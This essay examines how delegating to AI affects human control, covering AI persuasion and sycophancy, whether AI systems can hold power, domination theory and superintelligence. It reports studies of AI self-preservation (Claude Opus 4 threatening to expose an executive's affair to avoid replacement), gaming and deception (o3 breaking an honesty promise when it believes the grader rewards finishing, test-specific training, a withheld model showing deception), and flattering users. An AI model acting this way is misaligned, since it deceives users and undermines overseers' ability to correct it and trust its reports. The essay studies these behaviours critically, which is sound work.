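Automated reviewers may not notice when something is missing from the work they check. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a range of AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. In each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. A manager has the same difficulty when an agent reports that a task is complete but never found one of the files.

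### When delegation increases control

If control means being able to set goals and reliably achieve them, people often lose it by insisting on doing everything themselves, so it would be wrong to conclude that they should delegate less. Someone with appendicitis gains control over whether they live by letting a surgeon operate, even though they are unconscious during the operation and couldn't judge the surgeon's technique if they were awake. Someone facing eviction may have no chance in court without a lawyer.

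AI could extend this kind of help to people who can't afford a lawyer or get an appointment with a specialist. It could also make specialists better at their work. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study that used more than 2,100 case descriptions. Combining the diagnoses of medical professionals and AI models gave the most accurate results, and the advantage was greatest for complex, open-ended questions.

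Surgical patients keep control by deciding whether to have the operation, and they can change their minds until it starts. The surgeon has to tell them the risks and admit if something goes wrong. They can get a second opinion, and a licensing board or a court can hold the surgeon to account. People can control an agent without checking each action, so the poor results of human review don't show that delegation to AI must reduce control.

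Delegation increases a person's control only if the agent is better at the task than they are or frees them to do something more important. The person must also still choose the goal and be able to change it, which is harder to guarantee if the agent's advice changes what they want. The agent has to report truthfully, including on its failures. It should stay within limits and ask before doing anything that can't be undone. The person also needs someone else to turn to if the agent does badly. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers mentioned agents whose actions people could limit, see or reverse.

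Honesty can matter more than competence. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability q, and r is the chance that its user notices a failure and puts it right. The user then gets what they want with probability

q + (1 − q) × r.

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time but hides its failures, the user can't fix them and has a 90% chance of getting the outcome they want. An agent that succeeds only 80% of the time gives the user a better chance, 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 92%, if it always reports its failures and the user can fix 60% of them.

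The value of r depends on having an alternative. Klarna could correct its mistake with customer service because there were still people to hire. A patient whose second opinion came from the same AI model as the first would learn very little. Litvak's results are encouraging because different systems caught different errors, and using all of them found 22 more than using the best one alone. But if people stop practising a skill because AI does it for them, there may eventually be nobody who can give an independent opinion or take over the work.

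The comparison with doctors and lawyers works best when the agent serves the person whose life it affects. In Robodebt, the government, not the claimants, delegated the decisions. It chose the goal, saw the results and could have ended the scheme at any time. Claimants couldn't replace the software or change its instructions, and neither can drivers when a work platform's software closes their accounts. An agent can therefore extend its user's control while reducing the control of the people it makes decisions about. To keep some control, those people need to be able to appeal to someone who can change the rule as well as the decision in their own case.

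## How AI systems influence what people believe and want

Even if an AI agent reports honestly, stays within its limits and does exactly what its user asks, the user may lack control if someone else has shaped the request. Suppose a property company wants the site of a town's hospital. It could bribe the council to close the hospital against the residents' wishes, or use false figures to convince the residents that the hospital is dangerous. In the second case, the residents would vote for closure and the council would obey them. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the residents would have set a goal and achieved it, even though the goal served the company.

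Persuasion doesn't always reduce control. If a company proves to residents that their local hospital is dangerous, they are better able to protect their health. Everyone's goals come partly from parents, teachers, friends and advertisers, so a goal can be someone's own even if other people influenced it. Whether AI reduces people's control this way depends on how often it changes their beliefs and goals, and how.

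### What people ask chatbots to decide

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. AI rated the conversations, so no researcher had to read them.

Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of harm: inaccurate beliefs, value judgments that aren't really the person's own, and actions that don't fit the person's values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might tell them the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into putting economic growth first when they care more about wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't reflect their views.

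A transcript seldom shows what people value or what they do next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. Doctors have this potential too, because patients depend on them for both medicine and an explanation of their illness, but a good doctor doesn't misuse that dependence. The researchers counted the potential as severe when, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or someone handed over decisions in many parts of their life.

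The table gives the rates of severe potential that Anthropic reports, and the number of cases those rates would imply for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. It also gives the share of conversations with signs of actual harm.

| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Severe cases per day | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 | none found |
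| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 | 0.018% |

The researchers looked for signs of actual harm, such as people saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written, in conversations where the potential for harm was moderate or severe. They found such signs in about a tenth of the conversations with that potential to distort beliefs, and about a fiftieth of those with that potential to distort actions. The true shares are probably higher, because people may not notice the harm or may not return to tell a chatbot about it.

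Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development. Anthropic's own summary gives a slightly higher figure for relationships, 9.5%.

In these conversations, Claude agreed too readily with what people already believed much more often than it invented facts, which was rare. Some people thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude told them they were right. Others asked for complete scripts for messages to a partner, including how many hours to wait before replying, and seem to have sent them unchanged. Anthropic stresses that people asked for these answers and Claude complied. This differs from the usual picture of manipulation, in which someone sets out to change another person's mind.

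The problem may be growing. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had just released new models, but the rise continued for months, so the release can't fully explain it. People may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems with Claude, but a shift towards personal topics isn't the whole explanation, because the rates rose within those topics too. Users may also have submitted fewer ratings about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would make the remaining problems look more common.

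All these rates are rough. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human ones, but the scale has only four levels. The results also come from one company's chatbot, and other chatbots may behave differently.

### How chatbots learn to please

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, on all three measures. They did so less often than average when they showed signs of distorted actions or value judgments. But users who had come to believe something false, and seemed to have acted on it, still gave a thumbs-up more often than average.

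Companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and a second AI model, called a preference model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The company then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they were right to send their sister an angry message. If 70% of people prefer "yes" to an answer suggesting that the sister had a point, training on these ratings pushes the chatbot towards "yes", even if the sister did have a point. People also rate the answer before they find out how the sister reacts. The company may only want satisfied users, but it ends up with a chatbot that flatters them, which researchers call sycophancy. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to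 repair a conflict.

Training on preferences doesn't have to make this worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts to draw out harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to choose among them. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Increasing the number of answers to choose from barely changed how often the model chose a harmful one. So the model didn't show the bias found in users' ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either. Companies also train chatbots on written principles, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next.

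### How far AI can change political views

A developer can use similar methods to make a chatbot persuasive on purpose. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. Their chatbots then sent the reply predicted to be most persuasive out of at least 12. This increased the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9 on a 100-point scale, matching a much larger commercial model.

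The full study covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated how far they agreed with a statement, discussed it with a chatbot for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Across the conditions tested, the chatbots moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

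Personalising arguments added less than one point to AI's persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each person. Giving people a lot of information worked better. Models told to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive.

But more of this information was wrong. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive, since telling one to make things up didn't increase its effect. In *How do AI models persuade*, the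 UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that models making many claims may run out of accurate ones.

People's views of presidential candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. A conversation moved support by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of this lasted a month. Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Lin and colleagues found larger effects in Canada and Poland. The effect was more than ten points in a Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, a subject on which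 people probably had weaker opinions. In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing candidates.

AI can now out-persuade experts in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were offered prizes of up to £1,000. The chatbots moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. This suggests that the advantage comes from how much information AI can produce in a short time.

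AI can also affect what people do. In another of these experiments, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a chatbot raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effects on actions didn't correlate with the effects on attitudes, so opinion surveys alone may be a poor guide to how AI affects behaviour.

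One conversation doesn't change most people's opinions for long. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect of AI on their political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

A chatbot that people use every day could keep repeating its message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people who had already used the researchers' chatbot for a month. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

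Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by about 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about one.

One reason for the small effect is that 40% of the people assigned to hidden persuasion never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. But the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people who received the chatbot's arguments, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a full discussion. People assigned to hidden persuasion also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than others did and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

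This is good evidence that a company can't easily change political opinions just by giving its chatbot a secret instruction. A company could go further by training the chatbot to persuade or by controlling which sources it uses, but Velez and colleagues tested neither. Their result is also less reassuring about personal advice. The chatbot had to wait for a chance to mention basic income, whereas someone who asks whether to leave their husband has already raised the subject and wants an answer.

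### When persuasion and advice increase control

Someone who refuses a treatment because of a false rumour has less control over their health than they think. A chatbot that corrects the mistake gives some of that control back, even though it changes what they want to do.

There is good evidence that talking with AI can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which these conversations reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 33rd. Such beliefs are often hard to shift, but a chatbot can respond at length and with relevant facts to each person's reasons for holding them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. Whether AI makes people's beliefs more accurate therefore depends a lot on what developers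 and users tell it to do.

Relying on good advice doesn't in itself reduce a person's control. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who can no longer navigate by the stars haven't lost anything important if they have GPS. Someone who asks a chatbot how to word a difficult letter may express their values better than they could have alone. They lose control only if the letter doesn't express what they care about, or if they come to rely on the chatbot to tell them what that is.

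The quality of the advice also matters. Sharma and colleagues cite a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but are no better off in the long run. This weakens the case for relying on the advice, though it doesn't show that the advice harms them. A popular chatbot could give the same bad advice to millions of people, far more than a friend with poor judgment could mislead, and this could affect politics and the economy.

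### Telling influence from manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Some think manipulation must be hidden, while others think it works by bypassing a person's reasoning. A useful test that draws on both ideas is whether the person would still accept the influence if they knew how the AI system had chosen what to say and which of its claims were false.

One test of an AI system's influence is whether people would reject it if they knew how it worked. A patient who learns that a chatbot recommended a treatment because the best trials support it has no reason to reject the advice. Someone who learns that a chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their political views would probably reject its arguments or look for another opinion. Openly arguing for one side can pass this test, as a lawyer's speech in court does, but not if the argument depends on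 false claims.

Flattery usually fails this test, even if nobody intended it. If the chatbot would also have told the sister that she was right, neither of them can learn from its support who was right. Some people wouldn't call unintended flattery "manipulation", because they reserve the word for deliberate acts. But the person is still acting on a judgment that doesn't depend on the facts, which is the failure that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition describes.

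People often can't apply the test themselves. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Outsiders can do better because they can ask a chatbot the same thing many times. For example, they could describe a quarrel from each side and check whether the chatbot agrees with both. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could watch for chatbots whose answers to the same questions become more political.

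The test is least helpful when a person's values change gradually. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every day for a year and comes to care more about their career and less about their friends. They might know exactly how this happened and approve of it, but they would be judging the change by their new values. Their old values aren't a reliable guide either, since people often change for the better in ways they wouldn't have chosen beforehand. It may be more useful to ask whether they still hear from people who disagree with the chatbot and whether they could change their mind again.

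## Whether an AI system can hold power of its own

When a company secretly instructs its chatbot to argue for a policy, any influence the chatbot has belongs to the company. When a chatbot's flattery changes a user's beliefs, that influence is harder to attribute to anyone, because training can produce flattery even if nobody wanted it.

How to protect people's control over outcomes depends partly on whether an AI system could itself hold power over them, as a government or an employer does. If all the power belongs to the people who build and use AI, making those people answerable might be enough. But if an AI system can hold power of its own, people could lose control to it even when its owners are decent and accountable.

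### Models as a social technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models belong with writing, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to think of them as agents. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and official statistics condense a population into a few categories. Both leave out most of the detail. A large model condenses an enormous amount of human writing into statistical patterns and uses them to produce more text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

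People easily mistake such technologies for agents. Storytellers have always used invented characters to pass on information, and Farrell and colleagues describe chatbots as the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Humans and other animals can explore a changing world, revise their beliefs and come up with new goals. Farrell and colleagues think large models lack these abilities and won't gain them just by getting bigger.

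A technology without aims can still shift power between people. William Cronon's *Nature's Metropolis* (1991) describes how nineteenth-century Chicago traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators could mix good grain with worse grain until the blend barely qualified for the better grade, and keep the profit. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. The grading system gave power to the people who could exploit it. Farrell and colleagues similarly worry that the few companies that own the large models could take most of the gains.

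This view seems right about much of the power that AI creates today, but less convincing about what AI systems can be. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could one day be an agent. Their description best fits a model that answers one prompt at a time. It fits less well when an AI agent takes hundreds of actions to finish a task and changes its approach when something fails. Developers also train such systems by rewarding success, which goes beyond summarising what people have written. The comparison with older social technologies doesn't settle whether AI systems can be agents, because states and companies are social technologies too, and some philosophers think they are agents.

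### Agents that aren't people

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like things to be, and can act on both. A mining company can meet these conditions. It has forecasts of the price of copper and a profit target, and it opens or closes mines based on both. An AI system could also meet the conditions, whether or not it is conscious.

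List argues that "the company wants to raise profits" need not be shorthand for what its managers want, because we often can't explain what an organisation does without treating it as a single agent with goals. Economists do this with firms, and scholars of the Cold War did it with the United States and the Soviet Union. If a good explanation requires those goals, we have a provisional reason to think they are real, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity. The pedestrians on a street aren't an agent, because treating them as one doesn't help explain what they do.

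An organisation's view can also differ from the views of its members, as List and the political philosopher Philip Pettit showed in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose a town's council has agreed to close the hospital only if the building is unsafe and repairs are unaffordable. Its three members disagree:

| | Unsafe? | Repairs unaffordable? | Close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
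| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the council votes on each reason and then applies its own rule, it will close the hospital, although two of its three members think it should stay open. Someone who knew only what most members wanted would wrongly predict that the hospital would stay open.

*The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) compares modern states and corporations to robots. People have been building them since the seventeenth century to overcome human limitations, and the same basic design works in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. These states and corporations have made people richer and longer-lived, but have also fought world wars. If Runciman is right, AI systems are joining a world that artificial agents already dominate. He worries most about how states and corporations will combine with AI systems. They have always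 depended to some extent on the people who make them up, but might no longer do so if they could rely on machines.

The comparison with corporations has a limit, because people can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to its human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers (*From Slaves to Synths?*, 2026). This difference is a reason to be careful about giving AI systems the legal status of corporations, but it doesn't imply that they can't hold power. If anything, a system that could act without people's cooperation would hold its power more independently than a corporation does.

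Whether current AI systems are agents in this sense is partly an empirical question. A common objection is that a language model can't have stable beliefs or goals because it gives different answers to different prompts. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who reply that an accurate internal map of the world would help a model predict text, so training might well produce one. Gurnee and Tegmark found some evidence of this in 2023, in parts of language models that reliably encoded where places are and when events happened.

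List also argues that running an algorithm doesn't rule out having goals. A person is, at one level, only neurons firing, but we still need to mention beliefs and goals to explain why people vote or turn up for work. List's test is whether the goal makes a difference to the action, meaning that the system wouldn't have acted that way without the goal and would also have acted that way in other similar circumstances if it had the goal.

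A system can pass this test without having power of its own. A chess program has the goal of winning, and an agent that tidies an inbox has the goal its user gave it, but both serve other people's purposes. To hold power independently, an AI system would need aims that differ from its instructions and last from one task to the next, and some means of pursuing them.

### What experiments show about AI systems' aims

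In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in fictional offices where they could read and send email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model. In 96% of runs, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The experiment shows that a model can find leverage over a person and use it without being told to.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about lasting aims. The researchers wrote a scenario that left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and each run started afresh. When asked to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on how the model interpreted the situation. The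 models are also old, and developers have since changed how they train models.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train such behaviour away in older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. A drive for self-preservation that disappears after training in giving advice doesn't look like a fixed aim. But training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score without improving its results on separate audits. A good score can therefore mean only that a model has learned what to do in tests of that kind.

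*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training can give a model a goal its developers didn't intend. During training, an automated grader scores the model's work, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

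Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training, all before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents that reversed these preferences. They gave both copies a coding task that a model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

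| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more often as training progressed, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because it might have recognised a preference stated in the prompt as a test. Some models did recognise the test, and picked the user's preference because they expected graders to reward it.

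This experiment comes close to List's test for whether a goal makes a difference, since the researchers changed one belief and the behaviour changed with it. The experiment doesn't show what the model would do with power. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to certain kinds of situation, and a model that reasons about graders while coding may not do so in ordinary conversation. Their method also doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to another end, such as avoiding modification.

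If a model only wants a high score, whoever controls the grading has leverage over it, at least while the model expects to be graded. If it seeks approval to protect another aim, it has no reason to keep behaving well once graders can no longer affect that aim. Even a model that only wants a high score could be dangerous, because it might try to take over the grading.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. These reports show that OpenAI could still decide not to release the model. They are not evidence that the model had aims of its own, because a model can deceive people and exceed its permissions just to finish an assigned task.

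Researchers could get better evidence of a lasting goal by following an agent through weeks of unrelated work and checking whether it kept pursuing the same goal without being asked to. Until someone finds such evidence, the reasonable view is that current models can pursue unintended goals within a task, and that it is unclear how far those goals persist beyond it.

### Domination with and without an agent

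An AI system might have power over people without doing anything to them. Pettit's theory of domination, which comes from the republican tradition of ancient Rome, explains why this could matter. In that tradition, a slave whose kind master lets them do as they like all day still isn't free, because they can do so only with the master's permission.

According to *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), someone is dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. An employer who could fire people for their political opinions dominates them even in an election year when everyone may speak freely. Pettit considers domination most serious when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or managing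 one's own affairs.

For Pettit, a dominator must be an agent but doesn't have to be a person. He defines an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of the world. A local council qualifies, and so does a team of lifeguards who only choose among prepared plans. The lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who may swim. This definition doesn't exclude AI systems. A dominator must also be aware of its power, so to count as a dominator, an AI agent with access to a hospital's appointment system would presumably have to represent that it could cancel operations.

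According to Pettit, an agent dominates people only if it can interfere with them now, not if it might become able to later. By this standard, an AI system that isn't connected to a hospital's computers doesn't dominate the hospital's patients, even if it might gain access next year. The patients still have reason to worry about that possibility, but how much depends on how likely it is.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) discusses an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that algorithms can't be dominating agents because they have no will, and that replacing officials with algorithms could therefore reduce domination. An algorithm can't refuse a claim out of spite or impatience, as a clerk can. But Sparks and Jayaram add that people must be able to challenge the algorithm's decisions through officials who answer to them. Otherwise the algorithm may just transmit the will of whoever made it.

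Hamilton argues that the algorithms behind social media and advertising, and the companies that develop them, already dominate people. A man shopping secretly for an engagement ring may browse in private mode because he fears that advertisements for rings will appear on his other devices. He changes his behaviour even though nothing has interfered with him. The example is fairly mild, and it works just as well if only the company has power, so it is clearer evidence that people can be dominated through an algorithm than that an algorithm can itself dominate them.

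If only agents can dominate, a market can't dominate anyone. Nobody decides that a town's main industry will collapse, so on Pettit's account the people who lose their jobs have suffered a misfortune or perhaps an injustice, but not domination. Many philosophers find this account too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes several versions of the reply that social structures can also dominate.

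One version comes from nineteenth-century American labour reformers, whom the political theorist Alex Gourevitch has studied. A worker who owns no land or tools may be free to refuse any particular employer, but has to accept some employer to live. Before the worker takes a job, no particular boss dominates them, but they already lack the freedom to avoid such domination. The reformers blamed this on how society distributed property.

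William Clare Roberts finds a further argument in Marx. A producer in a competitive market has to base decisions on what is profitable, much as an enslaved person has to base them on what the master wants. A baker who would rather make better bread at a higher cost may go out of business. The baker can compete with other bakers, but that only strengthens the pressure on everyone, and the baker has nobody to complain to about competition itself.

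Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan put more weight on status. In the segregated southern United States, a Black citizen could avoid every openly hostile white person and still live among laws and customs that denied their equal standing. Ordinary white people maintained those customs without coordinating. On their account, a mugger with a gun doesn't necessarily dominate the victim, because society doesn't back the mugger.

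Pettit's defenders answer that structures make domination possible but don't do the dominating. Segregation gave white employers, police officers and neighbours power over Black citizens, and these people and their organisations were the dominators. Restricting domination to agents also keeps the concept from becoming so broad that everyone counts as dominating everyone else. The students in a lecture hall could throw out the professor if they all tried, but they don't dominate the professor, because no student can expect the rest to join in.

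The students do not form what Frank Lovett calls a "latent team", a group that has already solved, or is about to solve, the problem of acting together. Wealthy diners who see a homeless person enter a restaurant may be such a team, since each can expect the others to support throwing the person out. Copies of one AI model might form a latent team more easily than strangers do, because they would tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. If so, a thousand copies with a little access each could together have more power than examining one copy would suggest.

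The structural account is useful for AI systems that aren't agents. Suppose every employer in a region buys the same hiring software, and it rejects anyone with a two-year gap in their work history. No employer knows the others use it, and its makers never thought about such gaps. A woman who spent two years caring for her father can't get a job in the region, although no agent has power over her whole career. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar situation in real warehouses, where algorithms set workloads and cut the hours of slow workers, who usually can't contest these decisions.

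It would be odd to tell this woman that she is freer than someone whose boss dislikes them, since she has lost control over whether she works in either case. But agency still makes a practical difference, because an agent with aims may notice when people try to change it and work against the attempt. A structure with no aims can respond only through the people who benefit from it.

### Whether a friendly superintelligence would be a master

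The worry is most extreme for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything. Much of the research on this danger is about how to make such a system friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that friendliness wouldn't be enough. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky, and Sparrow replies that we would still be pets even if they treated us kindly.

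Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps, which come to roughly this:

1. Freedom is worth wanting.
2. Anyone who wants freedom should want nothing to dominate them.
3. Anything that has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.
5. So we should hope that nobody ever creates a superintelligence, even a friendly one.

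Most people will accept the first premise, and the next two follow from Pettit's account of freedom. "Arbitrarily" here means without the control of the people affected, so even wise and kind interference can be arbitrary. Sparrow spends most of his argument on the fourth premise, defending it against several proposals for making the system safe.

Sparrow argues that a system that interfered only when this was good for us would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. The system might instead ask us what we wanted and then do it, as a good government does. But a government's power is compatible with freedom because it is "hostage to reason": the government has to justify itself to citizens, who can remove it if it fails to convince them. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so nobody could remove it.

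Even if the system were certain never to want to harm us, it could still harm us if it wanted to, and for Sparrow this capacity makes it a master. We would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to act against our interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and wonders whether a system with them would be an agent. Such limits would also be risky, because they would fix the system's idea of our interests, which might be wrong.

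Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. He expects that people would flatter a superintelligence to reduce the risk that it turned against them, much as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them. He concludes that if there is a real chance of creating a superintelligence, we should reconsider doing AI research at all.

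Luck replies by applying the argument to God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in our choices, we couldn't remove God from power, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right, we should want God not to exist. Many people, including some who don't believe in God, would find this hard to accept, and Luck thinks they should reject one of the premises.

Luck rejects the first premise, at least in its strongest form. Luck imagines two futures. In the first, a superintelligence can't act against our interests. Humanity grows decadent and fearful, and destroys or subjugates all other sentient life in the galaxy to protect its luxury. In the second, the superintelligence can act against our interests and steps in to stop us. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though it contains a dominator. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal"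 freedom, which is as much as we can have while leaving something able to stop us for the right reasons. Luck compares this to parents' power over their children, which the children can't control. Most people think this arrangement is better than the alternative, though Luck accepts that adults are less vulnerable than children.

Luck agrees with Sparrow that a friendly superintelligence would probably dominate us, and argues only that this could be worth it. That seems plausible if the alternative is destroying the galaxy. The argument is less persuasive for ordinary government, because courts and rival states can stop people from doing terrible things without having unlimited power. People living under a superintelligence would also have to judge whether it was interfering for the right reasons, and might have no way to find out. Luck isn't especially confident that a friendly superintelligence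 would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

Sparrow's argument depends on the assumption that nobody could restrain the system, but companies can retrain or withdraw today's AI systems, and governments can restrict them. Any power these systems hold is therefore far weaker than a master's. People could still lose these checks without anyone building a superintelligence. A hospital whose staff can no longer schedule operations without its AI system can't easily switch it off, even if the system is no more intelligent than the people it replaced.

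## How leverage held by an AI system differs from that of a state or a market

People already depend on governments and markets that they can't switch off. A government office or a fall in demand can take away someone's livelihood. To judge whether depending on an AI system is worse, we need to compare what people can do in each case when they are harmed.

### One courier, three ways to lose the work

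A courier who delivers meals by motorbike could lose the work in three ways. The city's licensing office might withdraw the courier's licence, people might order too few meals for the courier to make a living, or the AI system that assigns deliveries might close the courier's account. The courier loses the same income in each case but has different ways to respond. The table assumes a democracy with working courts and no special law on work platforms.

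| Can the courier... | Licensing office | Falling demand | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| learn the reason? | Usually, because the office has to give one | Roughly, from prices and news | Often only a label, such as "fraud" |
| appeal? | Yes, to a tribunal or court | No | To the company, and perhaps to a court |
| leave? | Only for another trade or another city | Yes, if anyone else is hiring | Yes, unless other platforms use the same system |
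| withhold something the other side needs? | Very little | Very little | Work, but one courier is easy to replace |
| join with others? | Yes, through unions, campaigns and elections | Yes, but only to ask a government for help | Yes, but couriers seldom meet |
| have the decision-maker replaced? | Indirectly, by voting | No | No, though the company can do it overnight |

The office's decision holds for every employer in the city, and the police will enforce it. Because government offices have so much power, democracies make them give reasons, let courts overturn their decisions, and let voters remove the politicians in charge. In a dictatorship without these protections, the courier might well prefer to deal with the AI system.

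When demand falls, a courier has nobody to appeal to. But nobody has singled the courier out either, and the courier can look for other work without having to stay on good terms with anyone in particular. That freedom helps less in a recession, when few employers are hiring.

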